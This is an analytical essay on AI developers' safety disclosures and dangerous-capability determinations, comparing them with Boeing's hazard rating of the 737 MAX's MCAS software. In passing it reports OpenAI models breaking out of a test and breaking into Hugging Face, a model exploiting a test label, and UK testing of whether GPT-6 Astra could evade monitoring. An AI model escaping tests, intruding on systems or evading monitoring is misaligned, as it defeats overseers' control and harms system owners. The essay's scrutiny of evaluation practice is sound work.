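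In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promise and calling the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, published the letter. The lawmakers asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name the outside testers for each release and give the dates of their tests (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

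Google replied that it was keeping its promises and that the UK AI Security Institute and other outsiders had tested Gemini 2.5. It had not answered when Fortune asked about this in April. The reply partly addressed the complaint about outside testing, but the lawmakers were right about the preview. A promise to report on public releases achieves little if a company can let the public use a model for months before it counts as released.

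### How much the published reports explained

Reed and colleagues used the STREAM standard to judge how well the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro described the companies' tests, not how good the tests were. The standard's 28 criteria cover the threat a test relates to, how its designers built and scored it, how testers elicited the model's abilities, the model's results, a comparison with people, and the company's interpretation. For most tests, two of the three researchers independently marked each applicable criterion as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied. All three then discussed disagreements and voted on the few they couldn't resolve.

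| Report | Published | Test | Criteria at least partly satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | Errors in laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | Long questions on biological threats | 8 of 22 |
| Claude 4 | 22 May 2025 | LAB-Bench, its best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 June 2025 | Virology and weapons-related knowledge, its best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

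The Gemini figure is for the June report. Three months after launch, Google had at least partly met only about a quarter of the criteria on its best-reported tests. All three companies wrote their reports before STREAM existed, so none had broken a commitment to follow it.

Google gave margins of error for the virology test but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no margins of error. Reed and colleagues judged each of 23 criteria by the report that best met it, and found eight fully satisfied, eight partly satisfied and seven unmet.

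No company gave an example question or a full account of its elicitation. Anthropic described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons but showed none, so readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan something difficult. Reed and colleagues accept that some of this is sensitive, so they suggest publishing one question with the dangerous parts removed and giving the full elicitation details to an independent party who can publicly confirm that the work was good.

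These were probably some of the better reports of the time, since Reed and colleagues chose companies that had published enough to compare. Some other companies had published no report on their flagship model. The study also left out trials with human participants and open-ended probing by experts, which a company might have described better or worse than its question sets.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, found similar omissions. It scored 20 reports by developers and outside testers from 0 to 2 on nine kinds of information. The average was 1.25 for what the testers had examined, 0.35 for the access and resources they had, and 0.15 for how they were selected and paid. Missing details about access make it particularly hard to assess a conclusion that a model can't do something, because limited access can lower the model's test scores.

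A company can also choose which outside findings to include. OpenAI agrees on excerpts with its outside testers but has the final say over what goes into a system card, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025).

### What a missing document can show

Bankston offered two explanations for Google's thin April card. Google might not have finished its safety tests, or it might have finished them and decided to hold the results back until general release. A company might also delay a document because the results don't support its conclusion well. An outsider who sees only that information is missing can't tell which explanation is right.

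There is some evidence that developers rushed their testing. Transformer cited a Wired report that Google had hurried product tests and that several reviewers had quit because they felt the company hadn't fully addressed their concerns, though Google had since added trust and safety roles. The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had shortened its testing. OpenAI gave Transformer some information about its tests of Deep Research when asked, which suggests that the company had done at least some testing but was slow to publish it.

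Some of the findings that were delayed or left out were awkward for the developers. The public could use Deep Research for 23 days before OpenAI published its card, which contained the "on the cusp" warning about biology. Google's June report left out the experts' scores, which were awkward for its conclusion. But OpenAI published the same warning about o3 on the day it released the model, which suggests that awkward results did not cause the earlier delay.

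Company habits may explain some of the variation. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that the safety content in downloadable models' cards depended more on who had made the model than on its popularity or technical features. Company policy explains that more easily than decisions to hide particular results do. But policy can't explain all of the variation, because Staufer and colleagues' average scores for four Google documents ranged from 0.56 to 1.44.

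A late or missing safety document is stronger evidence of a poorly supported conclusion when companies with sound conclusions usually publish on time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fifth of conclusions that a model is incapable of serious harm are poorly supported, and that companies publish late in 60% of those cases. If they also publish late in 30% of the other cases, because staff are busy, a late document raises the probability of poor support from 20% to 33%. If they publish late in only 5% of the other cases, the probability rises to 75%. Where almost nobody publishes, an outsider can infer very little about any particular model from a missing document.

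A company that was too rushed to write up its tests may also have had too little time for elicitation. Outsiders therefore have reason to trust its conclusion less, even if it has nothing to hide.

Sometimes a company has a better reason for not publishing a separate safety document. On 5 March 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro with a system card that covered only Thinking. A post on the forum LessWrong, *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, criticised the omission and reported the same problem with GPT-5.2 Pro. Readers replied that a Pro version is probably the same model with scaffolding that produces several answers and picks the best. OpenAI had given a similar reason for not giving o3-pro its own card. The critics corrected their account but still wanted separate tests.

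OpenAI's earlier practice supports them. For GPT-5, OpenAI treated the ordinary version's results as good proxies for GPT-5 Pro's, but it tested Pro separately in biology because the extra computing could raise the scores and the model was near the High threshold. Outsiders don't know whether OpenAI did the same for GPT-5.4 Pro. The authors thought a catastrophe highly unlikely, largely because OpenAI's misuse filters still applied. They had noticed GPT-5.2 Pro's unexpectedly strong biology results only after mistakenly running a test on it, which cost $6,000.

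### Publication in 2026

Google was quicker with its next flagship, Gemini 3 Pro. It had published the card by 18 November 2025, the day of the launch, according to its list, which shows when each card was published or last updated. Bankston had worried that "once per model family" would mean no separate safety results for specialised versions. By November 2026 the list had separate cards for versions that handle audio, images and computer use, though a separate card doesn't necessarily contain new safety tests.

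OpenAI published long system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without the risk tiers it had promised. Its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 commits it to giving each new model a tier from one to three in four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026) reported the omission in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. OpenAI replied that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and that it was confident it had complied with the law. But the Midas Project pointed out that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control. In the Astra card, published two months after other OpenAI models had broken out of a test, OpenAI rated the model Critical for hacking but gave no tier for loss of control.

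A long document published on time can still be hard to check. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropic’s system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarises an outside review that found Anthropic had overstated how far readers could verify its claims. Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contaminated training data, and had added a safeguard that reduced performance on advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. Products built around models have even less documentation. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that only four of thirty leading AI agents had their own published system cards.

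At the end of 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) placed Meta, xAI, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud well below Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with major gaps in what they disclosed about risk assessments. The institute also found promising recent steps at some of these companies. It has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted, so it is not a neutral judge.

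Leading Chinese developers rarely publish safety results. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine of them released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), summarising a Reuters article, reports that SemiAnalysis could match safety results to only 31 of these models, nine of which had results at or before launch, and found no safety disclosure for 813. The companies may have tested privately. They also averaged about 95 releases each, presumably including many minor versions, so the count doesn't show how often their most capable models lacked results in 2026.

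Government-linked testers provide some of the missing information. CAICT, a Chinese research institute, tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in July 2025 and rated nine of them medium risk. But it has kept most of its published results anonymous, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, so readers can't use them to check a particular model. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, named the model it assessed, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released for anyone to download. It found that the model's safeguards allowed help with developing cyber exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards of the American models it used for comparison.

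## Developers that conceded, and explanations other than motive

Anthropic and OpenAI have both conceded dangerous capabilities before anyone had proved that their models had them, which is evidence that commercial pressure does not always determine when a developer concedes. But a developer can avoid most of the delay that a concession causes by waiting until its safeguards are ready, so the evidence is weaker if the companies had already built theirs.

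| Model | Safeguards at the time | Concession | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Ready; Anthropic had tried them on its previous model | May 2025, at launch | Same day |
| ChatGPT agent | Ready; an early version was already running on o3 | 17 July 2025 | Same day |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unfinished | "Cannot rule out" Critical, 7 August 2026; Critical, 1 September | 3 September |

### Claude Opus 4

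Anthropic began preparing for this concession before it had finished the model. It had judged Claude 3.7 Sonnet to be far enough below its threshold for biological and similar weapons, but had noticed some improvement on related tasks. After that launch, it decided to put stronger protections on its next leading model even if the model turned out not to need them, so that it would be ready before they were required and could find their faults early. It tested the new filters on Claude 3.7 Sonnet by offering rewards to outsiders who could get past them.

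Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some weapons-related tasks, and some outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. When Anthropic launched Opus 4, it still hadn't determined whether the model had crossed the threshold. It said it might go back to the weaker protections if further tests showed they were enough.

Anthropic called applying the stronger protections to Opus 4 a precaution, but it had less choice than the word suggests. According to its *Activating ASL3 protections*, company policy required them for any model that it had not yet found to be sufficiently far below the threshold. Given Opus 4's results, Anthropic could either apply the protections or postpone the launch and keep testing. Its earlier decision to start building them was more voluntary, and because of that decision, the concession probably delayed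 the launch very little.

Anthropic also ruled out that Opus 4 needed ASL-4, the next tier of protections. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the company had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, but its policy still contained no public definition. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Even so, Anthropic conceded one danger while asking outsiders to accept that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4, a claim they had little means of checking.

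### ChatGPT agent

ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code for its user, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in biology. A month earlier, in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), the company had said that it expected upcoming models to reach that level. It added that it had already put early versions of its safeguards on models it still rated below High, such as o3, and that this had helped it improve the filters and fix problems in how staff reviewed suspicious conversations.

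OpenAI could have cited plenty of test results to declare another model incapable of serious harm. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the agent did no better than earlier models on virology questions. It had the highest score for finding errors in laboratory protocols, but still scored below the median expert's 42%. o3 had scored 43% in April, but its score fell below the expert's after OpenAI removed more results in which the model might have looked up the answers.

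SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risks, judged the agent roughly equal to o3, except on tasks that required searching many sources. On ten questions that required such searches and that o3 usually got wrong, the agent answered four correctly and o3 averaged 1.5. OpenAI also gave seven experts a version that did not refuse requests. They thought it would mostly help people who already had laboratory experience, and that its mistakes could delay a semi-experienced attacker by months.

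OpenAI conceded anyway, reasoning that recent improvements could together carry a model over the threshold even if each looked minor by itself. Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025) quotes a post on X by OpenAI's Boaz Barak, who thought that releasing ChatGPT Agent without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible", although he couldn't say for sure that it would enable a novice to cause biological harm. *Risky Business*, by NTI, a non-profit concerned with nuclear and biological threats, recommended OpenAI's decision as an example for other developers.

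The same facts make the April decision on o3 look worse. If so small an improvement was enough in July, o3 must have been very close to the threshold, and OpenAI's safeguards had changed more between the two decisions than its test results had. The framework doesn't allow OpenAI to deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, so rating o3 High in April could have delayed its release. But a company judging an accumulation of small improvements has to draw the line somewhere, and any choice would look arbitrary. OpenAI also gave o3 some of the protection meant for High models without rating it High. The consequences of a High rating may well have influenced the timing, but the published evidence can't show that they did.

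OpenAI may not have finished all its safeguards even by July. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* pointed out that the company didn't say whether it had put the security controls for a High model in place, and that outsiders could hardly have checked such a claim. The concession became routine after that. *GPT-5*, the system card for OpenAI's next flagship, gave the reasoning version the same precautionary rating.

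### GPT-6 Astra

Astra is the hardest of the three cases to explain by commercial motive. OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for the model, a conclusion it had reached the night before from a few days of tests. It had not finished the safeguards, and eleven days later it still had many Astra projects on hold. By conceding, OpenAI accepted a delay to a model it planned to sell, even though a competing model, Anthropic's Fable 5, was already on the market.

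OpenAI's experts later asked Astra to break into a widely used browser, and supervised it but gave it no ideas. After 29 hours it had found several previously unknown flaws and escaped the browser's sandbox, the barrier that separates web pages from the rest of the computer. When the experts discovered that their copy of the browser lacked some of its normal protections, they told Astra to try the official version, and it succeeded in another 12 hours. It also turned an ordinary user's access to a well-protected operating system into full control within 12 hours.

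OpenAI could still have made a case for High by reading its criteria narrowly, but it didn't. In tests by the security company Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. OpenAI reported that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target and that neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. A similar result had supported OpenAI's decision in July to rate Sol below Critical. OpenAI could also have argued that one browser and one operating system weren't the "many" systems in its definition.

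The August announcement came in unusual circumstances, though. Seventeen days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. If it had then rated a model below Critical and that model had caused a second incident, the company would have found it very hard to explain. Denying the capability had become riskier, so even a company that cared only about money might have conceded.

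OpenAI did wait for the safeguards before formally rating Astra Critical. On 1 September it announced both that the model had reached Critical and that its protections were sufficient, and it released the model two days later. But the company gained little by waiting, because it had already started to apply stricter controls in August.

### Reasons to sound dangerous

A developer can also benefit from conceding that its model could cause serious harm. A blog post, *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), describes the Critical rating as "an admission and an advertisement at the same time" and argues that no buyer has ever rejected a product for being too powerful. OpenAI did little to separate the two. Its *Safety overview* (2026) opens by calling Astra the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed, and announces the Critical rating in the next sentence.

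One reply to the idea that companies seek out alarming labels is that most customers can't buy the dangerous ability. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra completed only 2.4% of requests for working exploits with its normal safeguards, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted security teams. An investor might still take the rating as a sign that the model is good at other things. But the blog post also includes a counterexample. Anthropic placed a Mythos model from the same week in a lower risk category of its own framework, though it scored about as well as Astra on the benchmarks they shared.

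Talk of danger can also encourage rules that burden rivals. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to extend its AI safety law, which OpenAI had lobbied against the year before, by requiring companies to monitor models during development and meet stronger security standards. Darren Kimura, head of AI Squared, which specialises in AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*) that the cost of extra staff, technology and review committees could protect established companies from newcomers. OpenAI had made much the same point when it opposed the law: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." Stokel-Walker (2026, *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*) sees a similar conflict of interest in the big American companies' warnings, which came as cheaper Chinese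 models were reducing their commercial advantage.

Kimura added that the rules might be necessary as well as convenient for OpenAI. The existing law applies only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, so small competitors would bear the new costs only if California extended it to them.

A company that wants such rules can warn about future AI in general without conceding anything about its own models. Such warnings commit it to almost nothing, whereas a formal determination obliges it to build safeguards. Admitting that its next model needs protections it hasn't built can therefore lose it money, even if it profits from the belief that AI is dangerous. For this reason, the incentive to exaggerate explains lobbying and publicity better than it explains the three concessions. Astra's rating also wasn't just publicity, since Irregular confirmed that the model could find and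 exploit severe unknown flaws in real products.

### Explanations other than motive

A developer may keep concluding that its model can't cause serious harm simply because it doesn't know whether the model can. Anthropic found that determining whether a model has crossed a threshold takes longer as the model approaches it, so an honest tester is most likely to be undecided in the cases where a mistaken finding of inability is most likely. OpenAI acknowledged that its biology assessments depended on hard-to-test assumptions about how someone would make a weapon. Even the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues produced results consistent with either a large benefit from AI or none.

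But uncertainty doesn't favour the conclusion that a model is incapable of serious harm. Anthropic conceded in the case of Opus 4 because it was uncertain, so a developer that cites uncertainty to support that conclusion still has to explain why it didn't concede too.

Tests also go wrong by accident. While SecureBio was testing ChatGPT agent, the product apparently changed. It stopped running long searches and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning, and its scores on some questions fell below o3's. Over a year later, OpenAI was still working out pass marks for new biology tests from internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, which it described as difficult. It retired an older test on proteins partly because unfinished versions of the model had learned from a label in the test's software that each question had only one right answer. That flaw could have made a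 model look more capable than it was. Immature tests produce errors in both directions, whereas a commercial motive should produce more errors that favour release.

Developers may also set thresholds high on purpose. On OpenAI's multiple-choice virology test, even GPT-4o, a much older model, beat the human average of 40%. If beating that average had been enough for a High rating, OpenAI would have had to put strict biology filters on almost everything it sold, whether or not a novice could turn the answers into a weapon. Developers can reasonably reserve the strictest protections for models that could contribute to thousands of deaths.

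This defence is more convincing if the company chose the level before it had a model close to reaching it. OpenAI last revised its Critical threshold for hacking sixteen months before it rated Astra. Its new pass marks for Critical biology tests are harder to judge, because it published them together with Astra's scores. It had begun replacing the old tests before it started testing Astra, but that doesn't show when it chose the new marks.

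Some errors may come from a shortage of people and time. OpenAI's seven biology experts spent three to five hours each on ChatGPT agent, and two SecureBio virologists spent about ten hours attacking it. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute couldn't complete some of its tests of how easily Astra could evade monitoring, and said limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis.

A small testing team can miss a capability without anyone wanting it to. But the company decides how many testers to hire and when to launch. Anthropic, for example, doubled its safeguards team before it released Fable 5. A shortage of testers that lasts for years is therefore partly a decision about money, even if every tester is impartial.

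### Patterns that would tell them apart

If developers adjusted their tests or thresholds to keep declaring their models incapable of serious harm, results should cluster just below the thresholds. Suppose 20 independent results fell within a narrow band around their thresholds. Without such adjustments, about ten should fall on each side, and the chance of 16 or more falling below would be only 0.6%.

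Nobody appears to have published such a count, and few developers have published enough thresholds for one, though Anthropic and OpenAI have published some. Among twelve results below a published threshold for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Sonnet 4, Opus 4, Opus 4.6 and Astra, only two were within a tenth of the threshold. One was Opus 4.6's score on difficult software problems. The other was Opus 4's result in the weapons-planning trial, and Anthropic conceded despite that result. The twelve results show no obvious cluster just below the thresholds, but they aren't a random sample and are far too few to rule out steering.

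Another sign would be developers rechecking only unwelcome results, which METR found Anthropic had done in its staff survey. OpenAI did better with Astra, rechecking both unwelcome and reassuring results. It questioned a perfect score on a hacking benchmark because the model might have remembered old flaws, but then wrote a new test with recent ones, and Astra did well on that too. It also corrected a score of 63% on a test of practical biology knowledge, which was below the 80% mark. Astra had refused to answer many of the questions, and OpenAI counted those refusals as correct, which raised the score to 90%. Outsiders can see only the rechecks that companies disclose, so neither example shows what usually happens.

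The timing of concessions is easier to observe but harder to interpret. Safeguards will often be ready when a developer concedes, whether it prepared responsibly or delayed conceding until they were ready. Suppose, with invented numbers, that safeguards are ready in 90% of concessions when cost decides the timing and in 75% when the company has prepared early. Each concession with safeguards ready then raises the odds that cost decided the timing by only a fifth, while an exception like Astra cuts them by 60%. A case in which a model clearly had the capability before the safeguards existed would be more informative. Of the models involved in these concessions, o3 comes closest, but it was unclear whether it had the capability.

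If competition pushes developers to keep declaring their models incapable of serious harm, they should concede less often when a competitor is about to launch, and more readily once that competitor has accepted similar burdens. OpenAI's concession on ChatGPT agent came eight weeks after Anthropic's on Opus 4, and its concession on Astra came four months after Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview over its hacking ability. That order fits the prediction, but it would also result if the companies' models were improving at about the same rate. Anthropic's 2025 concession fits less well, because OpenAI had not yet made a similar one.

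A developer under commercial pressure should also want to withdraw a concession when the evidence allows. From February 2026, the trial by Hong and colleagues gave OpenAI a respectable argument for doing so in biology. In September, OpenAI still treated Astra as High, as a precaution, and noted that further laboratory studies might change its mind. By then it had already paid for most of the safeguards, so keeping the rating cost much less than the first concession had.

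## The Boeing 737 MAX: a hazard rating set by the manufacturer

Outsiders rarely learn why an AI company placed a model below a threshold, because they can't read the company's internal messages. But investigators could read Boeing's after two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing 346 people. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure obtained an estimated 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, airlines, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and others. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff, describes how Boeing underrated the danger of a piece of its own software and kept to that view as its engineers raised doubts. Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the plane's certification complied with the regulations.

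### What MCAS did

Boeing put larger, more efficient engines on a 1960s design that sits close to the ground. To make the engines fit, Boeing mounted them further forward and higher up, which changed how the plane handled when its nose was high. Engine thrust could then push the nose up further and cause a stall, in which the wings lose lift. In one test manoeuvre, the pilot's control column also went slack where the FAA required smooth resistance.

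Boeing's solution was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. A sensor near the nose measured the angle at which the plane met the oncoming air. When the angle was too steep, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail, to push the nose down without any command from the pilots.

The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS read only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly reported a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down, and could do so again after the pilots corrected it. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed on 10 March 2019.

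### What each hazard class required

Aircraft makers classify a possible failure by the worst effect it could have. Regulators' published guidance then sets how rare a failure in each class must be.

| Class | Effect | Highest acceptable rate | Usual result for the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Much more work for the crew, discomfort or some injuries | 1 in 100,000 flight hours | One sensor may be enough |
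| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people | 1 in 10 million flight hours | Normally at least two independent sensors |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the plane | 1 in 1 billion flight hours | No single failure may cause it |

In a fleet that flies a million hours a year, these rates allow ten major failures a year, one hazardous failure every ten years and one catastrophic failure every thousand years.

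Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS as major in normal flight and hazardous in an extreme manoeuvre. It did not treat either rating as a reason to give MCAS a second sensor. If Boeing had rated the failure catastrophic, it could not have let MCAS depend on one sensor, and would have had to make MCAS compare both sensors or weaken it so that pilots could always overcome it.

Boeing knew how to build a version of MCAS with safeguards, because it had already installed one on a refuelling tanker for the US Air Force. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and had limited power. The pilot could switch it off by pulling back on the stick.

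### The four-second assumption

The rating depended on how quickly pilots would react. Boeing assumed that an unwanted activation would feel like a runaway stabiliser, a fault that pilots train for. The FAA presumed in its guidance that pilots would deal with that fault within four seconds.

In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a flight simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in at least six versions of an internal document on the system between 2015 and 2018. The document gave the typical reaction time as about four seconds and noted that a pilot who took more than ten seconds would be unable to stop the plane from gaining too much speed. No rule required Boeing to tell the FAA, airlines or pilots about this, and the committee found no evidence that it did.

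The catastrophic class allows so few losses that a typical reaction time is the wrong figure to use. If a sensor fails once in 100,000 flight hours, at most one crew in 10,000 can react too slowly before losses exceed the limit of one per billion hours. If one crew in 20 were too slow, losses would be 500 times the limit. A single slow run in a simulator can't establish how many crews would be too slow, but it should have led Boeing to test many more pilots before relying on the four-second figure.

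Those tests would also have needed to reproduce the whole emergency. Unlike an ordinary runaway stabiliser, a faulty sensor sets off several warnings at once, including a shaking control column and false speed and altitude readings. Boeing acknowledged to the FAA in December 2018 that it had not tested this combination in a simulator before certification.

The report describes three flights on which a faulty sensor triggered MCAS. Two of them crashed. On the third, a Lion Air flight the day before the first crash, an extra pilot who happened to be in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew which switches to use. The assumption about pilots was far too optimistic, though not absurd, since one pilot did work out the right response.

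### More power, same analysis

Boeing first designed the MAX's MCAS to move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and only at higher speeds, in conditions that airline passengers would hardly ever experience. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the plane handled badly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, about four times as much. Boeing didn't repeat its analysis of what would happen if one or more parts failed.

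The project's chief engineer approved this change. He later told the committee's staff that he had not known that MCAS relied on a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond.

Some of Boeing's engineers asked the right questions. In December 2015, one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. The same engineer raised the problem again in June 2016, after MCAS had repeatedly worked against a pilot on a test flight. Asked about faulty readings, a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. Another engineer asked whether the repeated activations were a safety issue and was told that they probably weren't, except that the pilot "could fight the MCAS input" and end up with the stabiliser badly out of position.

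Participants in a meeting on 22 June concluded that MCAS did not need to be redesigned to deal with a faulty sensor and that no more flight tests were necessary. Boeing later explained that a group of engineers and pilots had judged, from their "collective expertise", that crews could manage with familiar techniques. Boeing could have checked this by putting pilots in a simulator that reproduced a failed sensor and all the resulting warnings.

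Boeing and its critics disagree about how much the FAA knew. Boeing says it repeatedly told the FAA that MCAS now worked at low speeds, and that FAA staff saw the new version during test flights. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel that examined the certification, found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to describe the change. On the morning Boeing approved the redesign, its chief technical pilot asked the FAA to let the company remove MCAS from the flight manual. He told the agency that the system operated only "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". The FAA official who agreed to the removal didn't know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the pilot did.

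### What Boeing stood to lose

In 2011, Boeing faced competition from Airbus's more fuel-efficient A320neo and believed it had no time to design a new plane, so it updated the 737 instead. Airlines that already flew the older 737 would save money if their pilots could switch to the new one without simulator training, so Boeing made avoiding that training a design objective.

A contract signed in December 2011 also obliged Boeing to cut at least $1 million from the price of each MAX it delivered to Southwest Airlines if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had ordered 200 planes and could buy 191 more, so the clause could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

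Boeing employees connected MCAS to these costs in internal notes. In May 2013, the chief engineer listed it as a risk to the training objective. Later that month, a group of employees discussed dropping the name, because "every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost". According to an email of 7 June, they worried that stressing MCAS as "a new function" could lead to "a greater certification and training impact". They decided to use the name only inside the company and to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to the speed trim system, an existing feature that also moves the stabiliser.

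Boeing replied to the committee that it had repeatedly told regulators about MCAS by name and had called it new. The committee accepts that Boeing did not hide the system from regulators, and that MCAS was technically part of speed trim. It objects that Boeing chose that description to avoid scrutiny, and the email supports this.

These notes are strong evidence of why Boeing played down MCAS, but weaker evidence of why it chose the hazard rating. None of the documents the committee quotes shows anyone lowering the rating to save money. A catastrophic rating wouldn't have triggered the Southwest clause by itself, but it would have made the FAA look harder at how pilots would cope with MCAS, which could have led to simulator training. The committee found it difficult to know whether Boeing was being deliberately deceptive or showing poor judgement when it removed MCAS from the manuals and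 kept silent about the test data.

### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

The FAA lets manufacturers do much of its certification work. Boeing employees called authorised representatives checked designs on the agency's behalf. By November 2016, four months before it certified the MAX, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing.

The FAA at first kept the authority to approve two safety analyses that covered MCAS. In December 2016 it accepted one and delegated the approval to Boeing. In January 2017 it rejected the other because some information needed correcting, but at the same time delegated approval of the corrected version to Boeing. It certified the plane in March 2017.

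An authorised representative had agreed to the plan to describe MCAS as an addition to speed trim. At least four representatives knew about the ten-second simulator result. The engineer who asked about the single sensor was also a representative. The committee found no sign that any of them told the FAA, although in several cases they had no duty to. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

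Information also got lost inside the FAA. Its staff wrote 88 papers on particular issues with the MAX, none specifically about MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that Boeing had described the system to the agency in fragments, to groups that were not in contact with one another. It believed that if FAA engineers had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have noticed how much power it had over the plane.

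### The consequences for Boeing

Boeing and the FAA both kept to their positions after the first crash. In December 2018, the FAA estimated that without a fix to MCAS there could be 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, with more than 2,900 deaths, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In January 2019, Boeing told the agency that its reasons for leaving MCAS out of the training manual were still valid and recommended the lowest level of training. The second crash came in March. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so, and did not clear it to fly again until November 2020. Before that, it required MCAS to use both sensors, as Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020) reported.

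The crashes cost Boeing billions of dollars (Levin, 2020, *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says*), far more than the Southwest clause could have cost. If a higher rating had cost the company $400 million and the crashes cost it $10 billion, Boeing would have been better off financially with the higher rating at any probability of disaster above 4%. But the engineers who dismissed the warnings seem to have thought the danger was negligible, and even a ruinous potential loss does little to make a company careful if its staff are sure it won't happen.

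The criminal case against Boeing concerned deception, not the hazard rating. In January 2021, federal prosecutors charged the company with conspiring to defraud the United States, but agreed at the same time to defer the prosecution if it met conditions that included paying nearly $250 million in fines, according to The Texas Tribune's *Judge rejects bid by families of plane crash victims to throw out* (2023). The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company* describes what followed. In May 2024, the department found that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent fraud. The two sides then negotiated a guilty plea, but the judge rejected it that December. In May 2025, the department agreed not to prosecute.

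In return, Boeing promised to pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation for families, and safety and quality measures, Fortune (2025) reported. The deal let Boeing choose its own compliance consultant. The judge dismissed the charge in November 2025, although he agreed with the families' lawyers that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability", according to FlightGlobal. The families appealed, but in March 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that the department had not violated their rights (Fifth Circuit, 2026). In May the court refused to rehear the case, and its decision took effect in June. Civil claims have continued, and Law360's *Boeing, UN Worker's Family Set For 3rd Ethiopian Air Trial* describes preparations for a third federal jury trial over damages. A jury had acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022.

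Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The law still lets the FAA delegate safety findings to manufacturers, but it addresses the assumptions and omissions that led to the MAX's rating. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can operate a safety-critical function without a command from the crew, including how it might fail. The FAA must check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates the related safety findings. It also approves the employees who act on its behalf, and a manager who interferes with their work can face a fine.

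### Comparison with AI determinations

Several of Boeing's decisions resemble ones that AI developers have made about their models, though the committee drew no conclusions about AI.

| Decision | Boeing | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Relying on an untested assumption about people | Pilots would react in about four seconds | OpenAI released o1-preview before finishing its test of whether novices could do the laboratory work |
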